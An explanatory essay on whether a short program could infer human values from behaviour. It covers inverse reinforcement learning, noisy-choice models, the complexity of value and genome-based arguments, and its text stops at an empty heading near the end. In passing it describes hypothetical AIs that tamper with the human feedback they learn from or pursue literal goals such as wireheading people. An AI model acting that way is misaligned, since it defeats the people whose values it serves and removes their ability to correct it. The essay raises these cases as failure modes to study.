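# Can humans write a short program that infers human values from behaviour?

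## What it would mean for a short program to read human values from behaviour

Value learning is the branch of AI safety research that tries to infer an AI's goal from evidence about people, so that no programmer has to write the goal down. The evidence is mostly behaviour, such as what people choose, say, correct and avoid. The approach is appealing because human values may well be too complex to list, and a short program that inferred them from behaviour would make listing them unnecessary. Whether such a program exists is an open question, and the main reason for doubt is that the same behaviour can fit many different sets of values.

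In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of a man called Ben who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. Footage from the shop's camera would look the same in both cases, so a household robot that restocked his kitchen from that footage could keep buying the wrong fish. If the robot had already learned that Ben hates anchovies, it could infer that he had made a mistake. But it would have had to learn this from something else Ben did, which would also have required an assumption about how his actions relate to what he wants.

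A policy describes what an agent does in every situation. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and is the usual way to state a goal in machine learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. Ben's planner contains all of his skill and biases, including any habit of not reading labels. Someone who watches Ben for long enough can learn π, but they want to know R, and they never observe p.

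### From a choice to a number

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell considered an agent whose behaviour is already optimal. Even in this case, a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. The set always includes the function that gives zero reward to everything, since every behaviour scores the same under it. To choose among the candidates, they used heuristics that favour reward functions under which the observed policy beats other policies by as much as possible.

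People do not behave optimally, so later work mostly assumes noisy choice. The usual version is the exponential choice rule, or Boltzmann rationality, under which a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × utility). β measures how reliably the person picks the option they prefer. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the scale below zero, down to an "anti-rational" chooser who always takes the worst option.

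Take someone who picks tea over coffee 80% of the time. The rule gives

P(tea) / P(coffee) = exp(β × (utility of tea − utility of coffee)) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

and so the utility gap between tea and coffee is ln 4 / β, or about 1.39 / β.

| Assumed β | Kind of chooser | Inferred gap (tea minus coffee) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | fairly reliable | 0.69 |
| 1 | the common default | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | close to random | 13.86 |
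| −1 | tends to pick what they like less | −1.39 |

Every row predicts exactly the same breakfast choices. The record determines only the product of β and the gap, so ten more years of breakfasts would make the 80% estimate more precise without helping to determine β. Adding cocoa to the menu would not help either, because the same β multiplies every gap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise states that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, which means some choices where the researcher already knows what the person wants.

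The size of a single gap matters little. Armstrong and Mindermann note that multiplying a reward function by a positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so an AI that puts the gap at 0.69 and an AI that puts it at 1.39 will both make tea. Size matters when β varies between choices. Suppose the same person also takes the train over the bus 80% of the time, and makes that choice wide awake (β = 2) but chooses the drink half asleep (β = 0.5). The true gaps are then 0.69 for the train and 2.77 for the tea. A program that assumed β = 1 for both choices would put both gaps at 1.39, and so would treat missing the tea as no worse than missing the train, when for this person it is four times as bad.

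An error in the sign is more serious, since no positive rescaling turns −1.39 into 1.39. A negative β is probably artificial as a description of a whole person, but it is less strange for a narrow range of choices. De Font-Reaulx mentions a person who smokes only because they falsely believe that smoking barely affects their health. If β is positive, each cigarette counts as evidence that the smoker values smoking, even though they would quit if they learned the facts.

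Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential rule for an observer who knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available by some average amount. The rule is the probability distribution that satisfies this condition and assumes nothing more, and a larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. This argument is reasonable for such an observer, but psychologists also know that human errors are biased in particular directions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the rule is useful but argues for richer models of limited rationality, and points out that the rule is not the only plausible model of noisy choice. Market researchers, for instance, often assume that people maximise a utility that shifts at random from one occasion to the next.

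It is also safer to assume too low a β than too high a one. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Suppose the tea drinker's utility for tea really is 1.39 higher than for coffee, and one morning the person takes coffee. With β = 1, the true utilities give that choice a 20% chance. With β = 5, they give it about one chance in a thousand. The rival hypothesis that the person is indifferent gives it a 50% chance, so at β = 5 this single choice favours indifference over the truth by a factor of about 500.

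The rule is widely used commercially. Developers tune chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), practitioners typically use one fixed β for all annotators and all comparisons, although human errors are systematic. The paper's method uses a language model to estimate how likely each comparison is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowers β where the estimate is high. Because the adjusted β always lies between 0 and 1, the method can discount a biased judgement but cannot treat it as evidence for the opposite preference. Its notion of a bias comes from the language model and some labelled examples, not from the comparisons.

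Even careful methods tend to make a further simplification, which is to assume that a person's policy stays constant over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes this in earlier work on uncertain or suboptimal humans. The assumption fails for someone who has just moved to a tea-drinking country and is still finding out whether they like tea.

### Learning one task and learning everything

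Errors about tea do little harm, but whether such errors are tolerable in general depends on what the AI will do with the values it infers. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguishes two projects on this basis.

*What is narrow value learning?* describes narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want in a limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to novel circumstances. It places nearly all existing work on inverse reinforcement learning in this category. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the search for a utility function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI that optimises it better than people can will make the world better for them than they could themselves. That utility function has to be good enough for a very capable AI to pursue without further correction.

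The simplest narrow method is imitation, and its limits show why the ambitious project needs more than a good record of behaviour. A program can imitate Ben using only his policy. It can ignore the planner because it doesn't need to separate his aims from his errors, so it will pick up the wrong can whenever Ben would. Likewise, an AI that copied the tea drinker would serve coffee one morning in five. To do better than Ben by Ben's own standards, an AI has to identify which parts of his policy are mistakes, and that requires some account of the planner p.

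People can often judge a performance they could not give, just as a diner can recognise a good meal without being able to cook it. Shah notes that learning from people's preferences over behaviour can therefore take an AI past human performance while the method stays narrow. This is a partial solution, because it works only where someone can evaluate the result. Shah argues that people have not yet developed criteria for judging behaviour in situations no human has met.

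De Font-Reaulx is more hopeful about unfamiliar cases. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never shown this by running away from one. Other people can predict it because a scorpion would threaten his health, which he plainly values. He thinks an AI could likewise infer values from other values, without needing behaviour that shows each one. This seems right in the scorpion case, but the AI would still depend on having inferred the more basic values correctly, and those have to come from behaviour plus an assumption about the chooser.

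Narrow and ambitious value learning differ partly in degree. A program that learns which food someone likes is very narrow, one that learns their life goals is much less so, and one that behaved well on all possible inputs would amount to ambitious value learning together with some way of carrying it out. Shah leaves out the carrying out and asks only whether anyone can define the right behaviour, given unlimited computing power and data. He even allows experiments that place a person in an arbitrary simulated world with false memories of their life so far. These generous assumptions are useful because faster computers would not fix a definition that fails under them. A definition that succeeds would still leave practical dangers, such as an AI that acts on its estimate of the utility function before the estimate has settled.

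### What the program reads

"Behaviour" can include much more than purchases. Jeon and colleagues count demonstrations, comparisons, spoken instructions, pushing a robot's arm and switching the robot off. They also count the state of a room, since a row of shoes by the door is evidence that someone arranged them. They treat each of these as a choice from a set of options, and a program needs that set to draw the right conclusion. For example, switching a robot off is informative because the person could have left it running. Often nobody states the options, so the program has to guess them.

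Answers to questions are also behaviour. In the discussion below Shah's essay, one commenter suggests starting from what people say about how they want their lives to go. Shah replies that this assumes a model of human error in which people may be wrong in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. He thinks this model is better than most but could still be wrong.

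Brain data would add evidence that cameras cannot record. Stuart Armstrong's later research programme goes in this direction. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes him as starting with "partial preferences", which are simple judgements that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. But a brain scan does not show which activity is wanting and which is error, so the program needs rules for interpreting it.

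The widest input is a complete physical description of the world. The online proposal *Formalize the meaning of “a value system for a physicalist agent”* seeks a definition of what it means for a physical system to have particular values, which a program would need to read values from such a description. The program would also have to find the people in it. A wider input is less likely to lack crucial evidence, but it requires the program to do more interpretation.

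### What counts as short

"Compact" has two easily confused meanings. In the practical sense, a compact program is one that a person can write, read and check, perhaps a few hundred lines long. The mathematical sense is based on Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity. The first million digits of π also have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them even though they look random. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce them.

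K depends on the programming language. It differs between any two languages by at most a constant, but Armstrong and Mindermann stress that this constant can be arbitrarily large, and that defining a "reasonable" language is a long-standing open problem. K also ignores running time, and no general procedure computes it. A program could thus be compact in the mathematical sense but illegible, unknown to everyone and far too slow to use.

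A short program could specify human values at the object level or the meta level. An object-level specification is a program that states the values themselves. *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, denies that any simple object-level specification would be adequate. The proposal still under consideration is a meta-level specification, a program that states how to obtain the values from humans or from a description of the world. The length of this program does not include the data it reads.

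### Four claims in one question

To answer yes to the question of whether humans can write such a program is to make four claims:

1. A short program exists that takes some available evidence about people and returns their values.
2. People can find it.
3. People can know that it is right before they rely on it.
4. Real computers can run it, or run an approximation that is good enough.

Someone can accept the claim that such a program exists and reject all the others. Mathematicians have proved that many objects exist without being able to produce them, and a reply to the physicalist proposal expresses doubt that the search would succeed, because it would require modelling human imperfections as well as rational behaviour. Whether the program could be run is a separate question. Jeon and colleagues say that even for a simple robot, calculating exactly which reward functions fit a person's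 choices is often intractable, and researchers approximate it.

Testing a program's predictions is not enough to know that it reads values correctly. Anyone can check a prediction about Ben's shopping against next week's receipt, but the receipt does not show what he values. All four rows of the tea table would pass every predictive test, including the row in which the person prefers coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general result of this kind, which holds even for an observer who favours simple explanations. A program that predicted people perfectly could therefore still be wrong about what they want, so its programmers would need some other reason to trust it.

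## Complex values and short programs that learn them

Researchers want a program that infers human values largely because writing the values down looks hopeless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of very capable AI, calls the obstacle complexity of value. In his Arbital entry on the subject, he imagines an AI that can't observe humans any further once its programmers finish it. He argues that such an AI would do acceptable things only if its goal contained a great deal of information, so any goal short enough to type in would almost certainly be wrong.

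Yudkowsky goes further than the orthogonality thesis by claiming that "the right thing" can't be stated in a few lines. The orthogonality thesis holds that an AI of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, which allows for a brilliant machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. That problem would be manageable on its own, because if the right thing took five lines to state, programmers could type them in.

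### Frankena's list

For intuition, he uses the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures value for their own sake. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The list could be shorter if some items were only means to others. For example, if people want freedom only because it makes them happy, happiness could replace freedom on the list.

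Yudkowsky thinks reductions like this one work only for an agent with little power. An agent that wants people to be happy but can change the world only slightly might well promote freedom. A very powerful agent could make more happiness by creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. To test a claim that people want A only for the sake of B, he therefore looks for a third thing, C, that would produce more B than A does. If people find C repellent, they probably value A for itself.

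The test is fair, and it makes it hard to believe that the list has only one real item, but it doesn't show how long the list is. Frankena needed fewer than a hundred words only because his readers already knew what "love" and "beauty" meant. Yudkowsky claims that nobody could encode the list in a page of Python, since such words don't seem to have short definitions that separate the valuable forms from the worthless ones. He concedes that no one can establish this for certain without first settling some metaethics, that is, what makes a claim about value correct.

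### Intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility

Yudkowsky splits the thesis into three claims, which someone could accept or reject separately.

Intrinsic complexity is the claim that values consist of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. In one illustration, a programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation and several sets of labelled examples, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. After more explanation, it proposes a human in a simulated world. The programmer objects that beliefs should be true and friends should be real, and the AI asks what a good relationship is. Each of the programmer's answers gives the AI information it could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

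Yudkowsky himself calls this a very bad example that may still provide an important intuition. The AI in it does seem strangely obtuse, and a current chatbot can recognise without being told that a wire in the brain falls short of a good life. But it can do this because its developers trained it on an enormous amount of human writing, so this ability is not evidence that a short rule would have been enough.

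Incompressibility is the claim that nobody can reduce those facts to an elegant principle. Yudkowsky's main reason is a counting argument. Suppose an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1000 bytes. There are far more 1000-byte strings than there are shorter programs to produce them, so most such strings have no shorter description. He writes that fewer than 1 in 1024 of them will compress to 990 bytes.

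That figure is true but far too generous. Ten bytes are 80 bits. There are 2^8000 strings of 1000 bytes and only about 2^7920 programs of 990 bytes or fewer, and each program outputs at most one string. So the share of strings that compress this far is at most about

2^7920 / 2^8000 = 2^−80

or roughly 1 in 1.2 × 10^24. A ratio of 1 in 1024 is 2^−10, which corresponds to a saving of ten bits, so Yudkowsky may have mixed up bits and bytes.

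The corrected number applies to strings drawn at random, so the argument is weaker for human values than it looks. Centuries of records of planetary positions would fill many books, yet Newton's laws, with a modest list of masses and starting positions, reproduce nearly all of them. An astronomer in 1600 who reasoned by counting strings would have concluded that such a summary was unlikely to exist. Counting gives a starting presumption against any particular reduction, but evidence about the process that produced the string weakens that presumption. We have some such evidence for human values, since evolution and upbringing produced them.

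Yudkowsky grants that no single argument shows that every proposed reduction of value must fail, but he points to past attempts that he considers failures. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce it to better compression of sensory data. This record is some evidence against such reductions, but only weak evidence against those nobody has tried yet.

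Fragility is the claim that a nearly correct specification of human values can be nearly worthless. If the full specification takes 1000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI's specification includes everything about a good life except that somebody conscious has to experience it.

Complex values aren't necessarily fragile. A photograph contains a lot of information, but people can still recognise the face in it after 5% of the pixels are deleted. Values may be partly like that, because a future without adventure would presumably lose less value than one without consciousness. The example of the missing observer shows that some omissions are fatal, but not how many.

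Even a few would be a problem for value learning. Yudkowsky worries that an AI's training examples may not contain the distinctions needed to determine every byte. Every happy life in the examples belongs to someone conscious, so they never separate happiness that somebody feels from the outward signs of happiness. An AI could fit all of them without learning that somebody has to feel the happiness.

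He contrasts this with learning facts. Natural selection shaped human minds to find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes, and the same minds later worked out how planets move. He thinks this was possible because factual reasoning has a small core, roughly a preference for simple hypotheses that match the evidence. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well on several problems may still go wrong on a very different one.

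Yudkowsky explains the difference in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, which he first posted in 2022. When someone holds a false belief, one of their predictions eventually turns out to be wrong. Nothing similar happens when a utility function matches the programmers' wishes in every case they test but differs from them elsewhere. The four rows of the tea table are a small example of this.

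### What the thesis leaves open

Even if all three claims are true, they don't settle whether a short program can infer human values, because the thesis denies only that there is a simple and "non-meta" solution. When a reader on Arbital asked what "non-meta" meant, Yudkowsky gave three examples of the meta-level specifications it excludes. One is coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Another is an AI that learns values from labelled data and asks when the data are ambiguous. The third is a system that models human minds in order to do what people mean.

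A standard inequality about Kolmogorov complexity shows how much shorter such a specification can be than a program that states the values themselves. Let V be a full statement of human values and let W be a description of the world, including its people. Then

K(V) ≤ K(W) + K(V given W) + c

where K(V given W) is the length of the shortest program that outputs V when it receives W as input, and c is a constant. To see why this holds, take the shortest program that outputs W and feed its result to the shortest program that turns W into V. The two together output V, so the shortest program for V can't be longer than the pair plus a few instructions for joining them. (Strictly, c is constant only if each program marks its own end. Otherwise the inequality needs a small extra term.)

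An object-level specification of human values V has to be at least K(V) long, where K(V) is the length of the shortest program that outputs V. A meta-level specification can be as short as K(V given W), the length of the shortest program that outputs V when given the world W as input. K(V) can be huge while K(V given W) is small, as long as the world supplies the missing information. For example, a one-line program that prints the third file in a folder will output an entire encyclopaedia if that file contains one.

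Machine learning offers a less trivial case. Yudkowsky compares coding worthwhile happiness by hand to writing a formal rule that recognises pictures of cats, which he regards as impossible. Programmers never wrote a good rule for cats, but they did write short training programs that used labelled photographs to produce complex networks, containing millions of numbers, that recognise cats very well. The comparison is weak in one respect, because anyone can check the label on a photograph of a cat, but nobody has a reliable set of labels for what people ultimately value.

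The inequality also doesn't show that K(V given W) is small. K(V given W) can't exceed K(V) by more than a constant, because a program can ignore W and print V from a stored copy. But it could be almost as large as K(V) if the world held no readable trace of human values. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, gives a reason to doubt this possibility. He argues that all the complexity needed to specify value must in some sense be inside human brains, because people can't talk about something that nothing in their brains points to. The difficulty is then to write a program that extracts this information.

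Strictly speaking, even K(V) might be small, because K ignores running time. Yudkowsky considers a simple machine, with perhaps a hundred states, that re-runs evolutionary history until it finds a species like humanity. The machine could create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species along the way. It would need far more computing power than is practical and would do terrible harm to the minds inside it. He therefore defines the thesis relative to methods of building AI that are workable and morally acceptable, and to specifications that people could reliably know to be right. This makes the thesis much more useful, but it is no longer a claim about K alone.

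One commenter on Arbital doubts that the degree of complexity matters much, because people need an indirect method whenever they are not ready to commit irrevocably to a written goal. The commenter argues that they would not be ready even if everyone were certain that they wanted only as much diamond as possible. Yudkowsky replies that complexity also makes modest requests hard. For example, it is hard to ask an AI to paint all the cars pink without ending up with galaxies full of pink cars. If good and catastrophic outcomes were easy to tell apart in such simple tasks, people could put off the deeper questions and still have a useful AI.

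### The missing pseudocode

Yudkowsky's position on meta-level programs is more open than his reputation suggests. In the 2017 page, he separates complexity of value from the question of how long a program must be to read values from a full description of the material universe. He then describes a narrower version, in which the program must safely and reliably identify a limited task from either the observations an AI could reasonably get while cooperating with its programmers or a model of humans that the AI could reasonably build. His example is to develop molecular nanotechnology, use it to make a single strawberry, and stop, with as few side effects as possible.

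He writes that "we have no strong reason" to think the functions required for this narrow version are highly complex in an absolute sense. He doesn't say the same of the ambitious version, in which the program has to return everything people value. Less encouragingly, he adds that nobody had proposed satisfactory pseudocode for any variant of the problem, even in principle. Pseudocode is an outline of a program in half-formal language, so he was asking for considerably less than working software.

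He mentions several obstacles. An AI can tamper with the human signals it is supposed to learn from, and humans make mistakes, especially about complicated questions. He also thinks nobody has a realistic scheme for identifying any goal in terms flexible enough to describe the material universe. For example, a programmer can write the word "strawberry", but the AI might represent the world as fields, molecules, or something no human has thought of, and the program has to pick out strawberries in whatever terms the AI uses. The one exception he allows is to wait until the AI has developed its concepts, inspect them, and program the goal by hand.

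He thought it wouldn't help much to have a program search for the value-reading rule itself. The only proposal he saw for this was to give the AI a channel that signals correct answers and let it look for programs that fit. Unless the resulting rule were compact and readable, people would have little reason to trust it outside the tests. His example is the rule "something good just happened if the humans smiled", which could look fine on a small scale and fail badly on a large one.

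His page is dated February 2017, and researchers have published more explicit candidates since then. But by 2022 he had become more pessimistic. In the MIRI list he considers ambitious value learning, which aims for an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection. He judges that the complexity of what would need to be "aligned or meta-aligned" is far out of reach for a first try, and he includes the data and the learning algorithm as well as the values to be learned. So he rejects the meta-level route too, at least for a first try.

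The words "first try" matter because Yudkowsky expects that people will get only one attempt with an AI powerful enough for a mistake to kill everyone, so they cannot find a working method by the usual trial and error. He says the problem is not impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that really work.

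He compares the situation to the history of neural networks. For decades, the artificial neurons in most networks used a smooth, S-shaped function called a sigmoid, which worked badly in networks with many layers. A far simpler function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, works much better, but the field took decades to find, test and adopt it. Its formula is only a few characters long, so even a short solution can evidently be very hard to find. Researchers looking for a better function could at least test each candidate by training a network and measuring its performance, whereas people looking for a program that infers human values have no such test.

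The passage in the 2022 list gives little argument beyond stating that human values are "too weird and complicated" to teach an AI on the first attempt, and it gives no estimate of how long the program would be. It is best read as a judgement about whether people will find the program in time and recognise it. The first of the four claims, that the program exists, therefore has about as much support as it had after the 2017 page.

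### The argument from the genome

The size of the human genome is the most concrete reason to think that something compact lies behind human values. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The inborn mechanisms people use to develop their values have to fit into that space, together with the instructions for the rest of the body.

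The alignment researcher John Wentworth distinguishes human values from the generators of human values. He agrees with Yudkowsky that the values are complex, but he thinks the generators can be fairly simple. They take in a great deal of data from the world and produce values, so everything else comes from the environment. If researchers worked out what the generators are and gave an AI data similar to what humans receive as they grow up, Wentworth thinks the AI should be able to reconstruct human values, to within the normal variation between people raised in similar surroundings.

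The bound of 775 megabytes is too loose to be very useful in practice. A program of a few hundred lines takes up perhaps ten kilobytes, and the genome has room for more than 70,000 of those. To get a much smaller bound, one has to identify which part of the genome matters for motivation. This is difficult because genes that aren't specific to the brain can also affect values. Thyroid disorders, for example, affect mood, and mood affects what people want, so a gene that helps to build the thyroid has some influence on values. The same could be said of genes for pain receptors in the skin or for the timing of puberty.

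Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, approaches the question through neuroscience. He divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out more or less random and acquires its contents during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on logic specified by the genome and supplies the inborn drives that train the learning subsystem. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, calls Byrnes's account a remarkable synthesis of the literature. The neuroscientist who wrote it had suggested in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain.

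In a *Book review* of Gareth Leng's *The Heart of the Brain*, Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that reasonably comprehensive pseudocode for the human hypothalamus would run to a few thousand lines. He is more confident that it would not take millions. The hypothalamus takes up about 4 cubic centimetres, or 0.3% of the volume of an adult brain. Byrnes compares its work to the part of a company's software that implements specific business rules. In his invented example, roughly, if the animal is about to starve, the code reduces its sex drive, raises its tolerance for pain, makes it feel hungry and increases the reward for eating.

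A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique from behaviour genetics, also estimates that the inborn reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines to describe, while everything an adult likes or desires would take millions or billions. The gap is plausible, because computer scientists have deliberately produced similar ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program for chess and other board games, learned chess by playing a very large number of games against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In doing so, it developed judgements about chess positions that nobody could write out.

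At 40 characters a line, 5000 lines come to about 200 kilobytes, nearly 4000 times smaller than the genome. But the estimate is for pseudocode, which leaves out a lot of detail. One line in Byrnes's sample is "Make it feel hungry", and someone would still have to write the code that does this before the program could run. The estimate also excludes the brainstem, which Byrnes thinks holds some of the inborn rules too. "A few thousand lines" is therefore better evidence of the number of separate rules than of the length of a working program.

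Byrnes has since tried to specify some of the rules. In *Social drives 1* (2025) he writes that the brain's reward function contains dozens of drives, and focuses on one he calls Sympathy Reward. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) he defines Sympathy Reward as the reward a person gets from thinking that a friend feels pleasure, with a corresponding penalty if the friend seems unhappy. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about that person, and Byrnes believes it grows into pride, a wish to be liked and a habit of following norms. Both drives have hostile counterparts, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights.

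Byrnes wants to build the friendly drives into a machine and leave out the hostile ones. *My AGI safety research* (2025) describes a plan to work out how human social instincts operate and put them, or something inspired by them, into an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the broad abilities of a human. In the 2026 notes, he argues that Sympathy Reward alone could produce a machine that straps everyone to tables on heroin drips, which is close to what the AI in Yudkowsky's dialogue proposed. He hopes that Approval Reward would push against this, but he finds its effects even harder to work out and still describes the choice of a reward function as unsolved.

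### What a generator needs and what it produces

A short generator is short only because it relies on a lot of other material. The genome needs a cell that can interpret it, a womb, a body and a childhood among other people. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) rejects the picture of the genome as a blueprint or an algorithm, which makes it seem natural to count its letters like lines of code. The count of 775 megabytes correctly measures the sequence but doesn't include the machinery that gives the sequence its effects.

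Values also depend on culture. People in the Stone Age had much the same genes as people today but presumably rather different values, so a large part of the difference must come from their surroundings. Wentworth can accept this, since his proposal includes the kind of data humans grow up with. But most of the data an AI could easily get is text and video, and nobody knows whether this would have the same effect as being hungry, being small and depending on one's parents. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes warns that human instincts have always operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, and that no one should assume they would lead to the same behaviour in a machine.

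A more basic difficulty is that the generator makes a new person with new values, while value learning is supposed to find the values of people who already exist. Suppose researchers had a perfect copy of the process that produced Ben, the man with the can of anchovies. Running it again with a similar childhood would produce something like an identical twin, and identical twins don't always like the same foods. The program would still have to observe Ben to find out whether he likes anchovies.

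It would then face the problem of the planner again. The same genes and upbringing gave Ben both his desires and his biases, so even someone who understood every step of his development would still need a principle for deciding which parts of his behaviour express his values.

Byrnes's plan avoids this because it aims to build a machine that cares about people roughly as decent people care about each other, without trying to read anyone's values. That may be a good plan, or at least the best one available, but it wouldn't show whether a short program can infer human values from behaviour. It also gives up some of the safety that ambitious value learning was meant to provide, since human-like motives may not suit a being with far more power than any human. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes considers the worry that honesty and helpfulness depend on some chance of getting caught, but the pessimist and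 optimist he imagines don't settle the matter.

Alex Turner raises a different problem in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. He points out that it is hard to find where a trained neural network represents trees. Genetic instructions that depended on locating a concept in the brain would run into the same problem. A person's concept of death forms through learning and probably doesn't end up in a predictable place, so the genome can't contain an instruction to trigger fear whenever the neurons for "death" become active. Turner infers that there are many values and biases that the genome cannot specify directly.

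This partly supports the case for small generators. If the genome can't refer to death, friendship or justice, then such values have to grow out of simpler signals, and the inborn part may be even smaller than it looks. But it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to write a compact program by hand, because a programmer who wants to refer to "what this person values" inside an AI's learned picture of the world has the same problem as the genome. Yudkowsky had raised a similar difficulty about strawberries.

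The genome could in principle get round this by carrying a few crude templates of an important thing and, once the brain had formed, connecting the inborn reaction to whichever neurons responded most strongly to them. Byrnes gives a more detailed answer, which he calls a sketch, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He asks how the brain state that represents being insulted comes to trigger the right inborn reaction, given that the learned concept has no label. His proposed solution combines rough visual detectors in the midbrain, a learning process in the amygdala and signals from the brainstem that direct attention and control how fast the brain learns. The brain would use a simple detector's output as a training signal to learn which of its own concepts tend to go with the thing detected. If something like this is right, Turner's argument rules out direct references to learned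 concepts but not indirect ones.

The genome argument shows that not everything that gives rise to complex values has to be complex. Children inherit less than 800 megabytes of genetic information and, with an upbringing, regularly develop adult values that nobody could list. But the genome sets no limit on K(V given W) for a program that reads the values of existing people, and Byrnes's estimate of a few thousand lines is for a different program.

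People's ability to infer what others want is a closer precedent. A friend who saw Ben pick up the anchovies might guess that he had misread the label. Whatever in the friend's brain makes that guess also developed from a genome of ordinary size and an ordinary amount of experience, so the ability to infer everyday human wants can evidently develop from a fairly compact start. Nobody knows how to write that ability as a program, and nobody has ever had to rely on a friend's guesses to direct a machine that accepts no correction. The friend also uses assumptions about what people like Ben usually want and which mistakes they usually make, and Ben's behaviour alone probably could not have supplied them.

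## Why behaviour and simplicity alone do not fix a person's values

Ben's friend can guess that Ben misread a label because the friend already has opinions about what people like Ben want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a program that starts without such opinions cannot work them out from any amount of behaviour, even with a general preference for simple explanations. They prove part of this claim and conjecture the rest.

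In the easiest case, the observer knows the environment and the person's entire policy, and so can predict what the person would do in any situation, including ones that never arise. The observer then only has to split the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

### Four readings of one diet

Suppose Clara eats cake at home and salad at work. Her policy is π(home) = cake and π(work) = salad. Most people who knew her would say she values her health and slips at home, but at least three other pairs of values and decision procedures fit the same policy.

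| Reading | Planner | Reward function | Predicted acts | What an AI maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | cake at home, salad at work | nothing in particular |
| Greedy | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for cake at home and salad at work, otherwise 0 | cake at home, salad at work | keep her diet as it is |
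| Anti-greedy | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for cake at home and salad at work, otherwise 0 | cake at home, salad at work | give her salad at home and cake at work |
| Sensible | takes the highest reward at work, but cake at home whatever the reward | 1 for salad, 0 for cake | cake at home, salad at work | help her eat salad at home too |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. Each pair encodes the whole policy in either the planner or the reward function and leaves the other almost empty.

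Their Theorem 1 shows that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Clara's diet is therefore compatible with a reward function that depends only on postage stamps. Conversely, any planner that can produce π will produce it from some reward function, so we can infer very little about the planner from the policy either.

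Asking Clara doesn't help, because her answers are part of her policy too. If she says "I wish I hadn't eaten that", then under the greedy reading she gets one reward for eating the cake and another for saying she regrets it. To treat the sentence as evidence about the cake, the observer has to assume that Clara's regrets reveal what she values.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a value or a mistake. No observation of behaviour can establish such an assumption, so the programmer supplies it. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests a few that could be built into a program, such as the plausible assumptions that regret is bad and that conclusions drawn from speech and from actions should mostly agree.

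Probability theory doesn't remove the need for them. To update on Clara's policy, an observer needs the probability of that policy given each reward function:

P(π | R) = sum over all planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

For planners like those in the table, P(π | R, p) is 1 if p(R) = π and 0 otherwise. The likelihood of R is therefore the total prior probability of the planners that turn R into Clara's diet, which is undefined until someone specifies P(p).

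### Why more observation does not settle it

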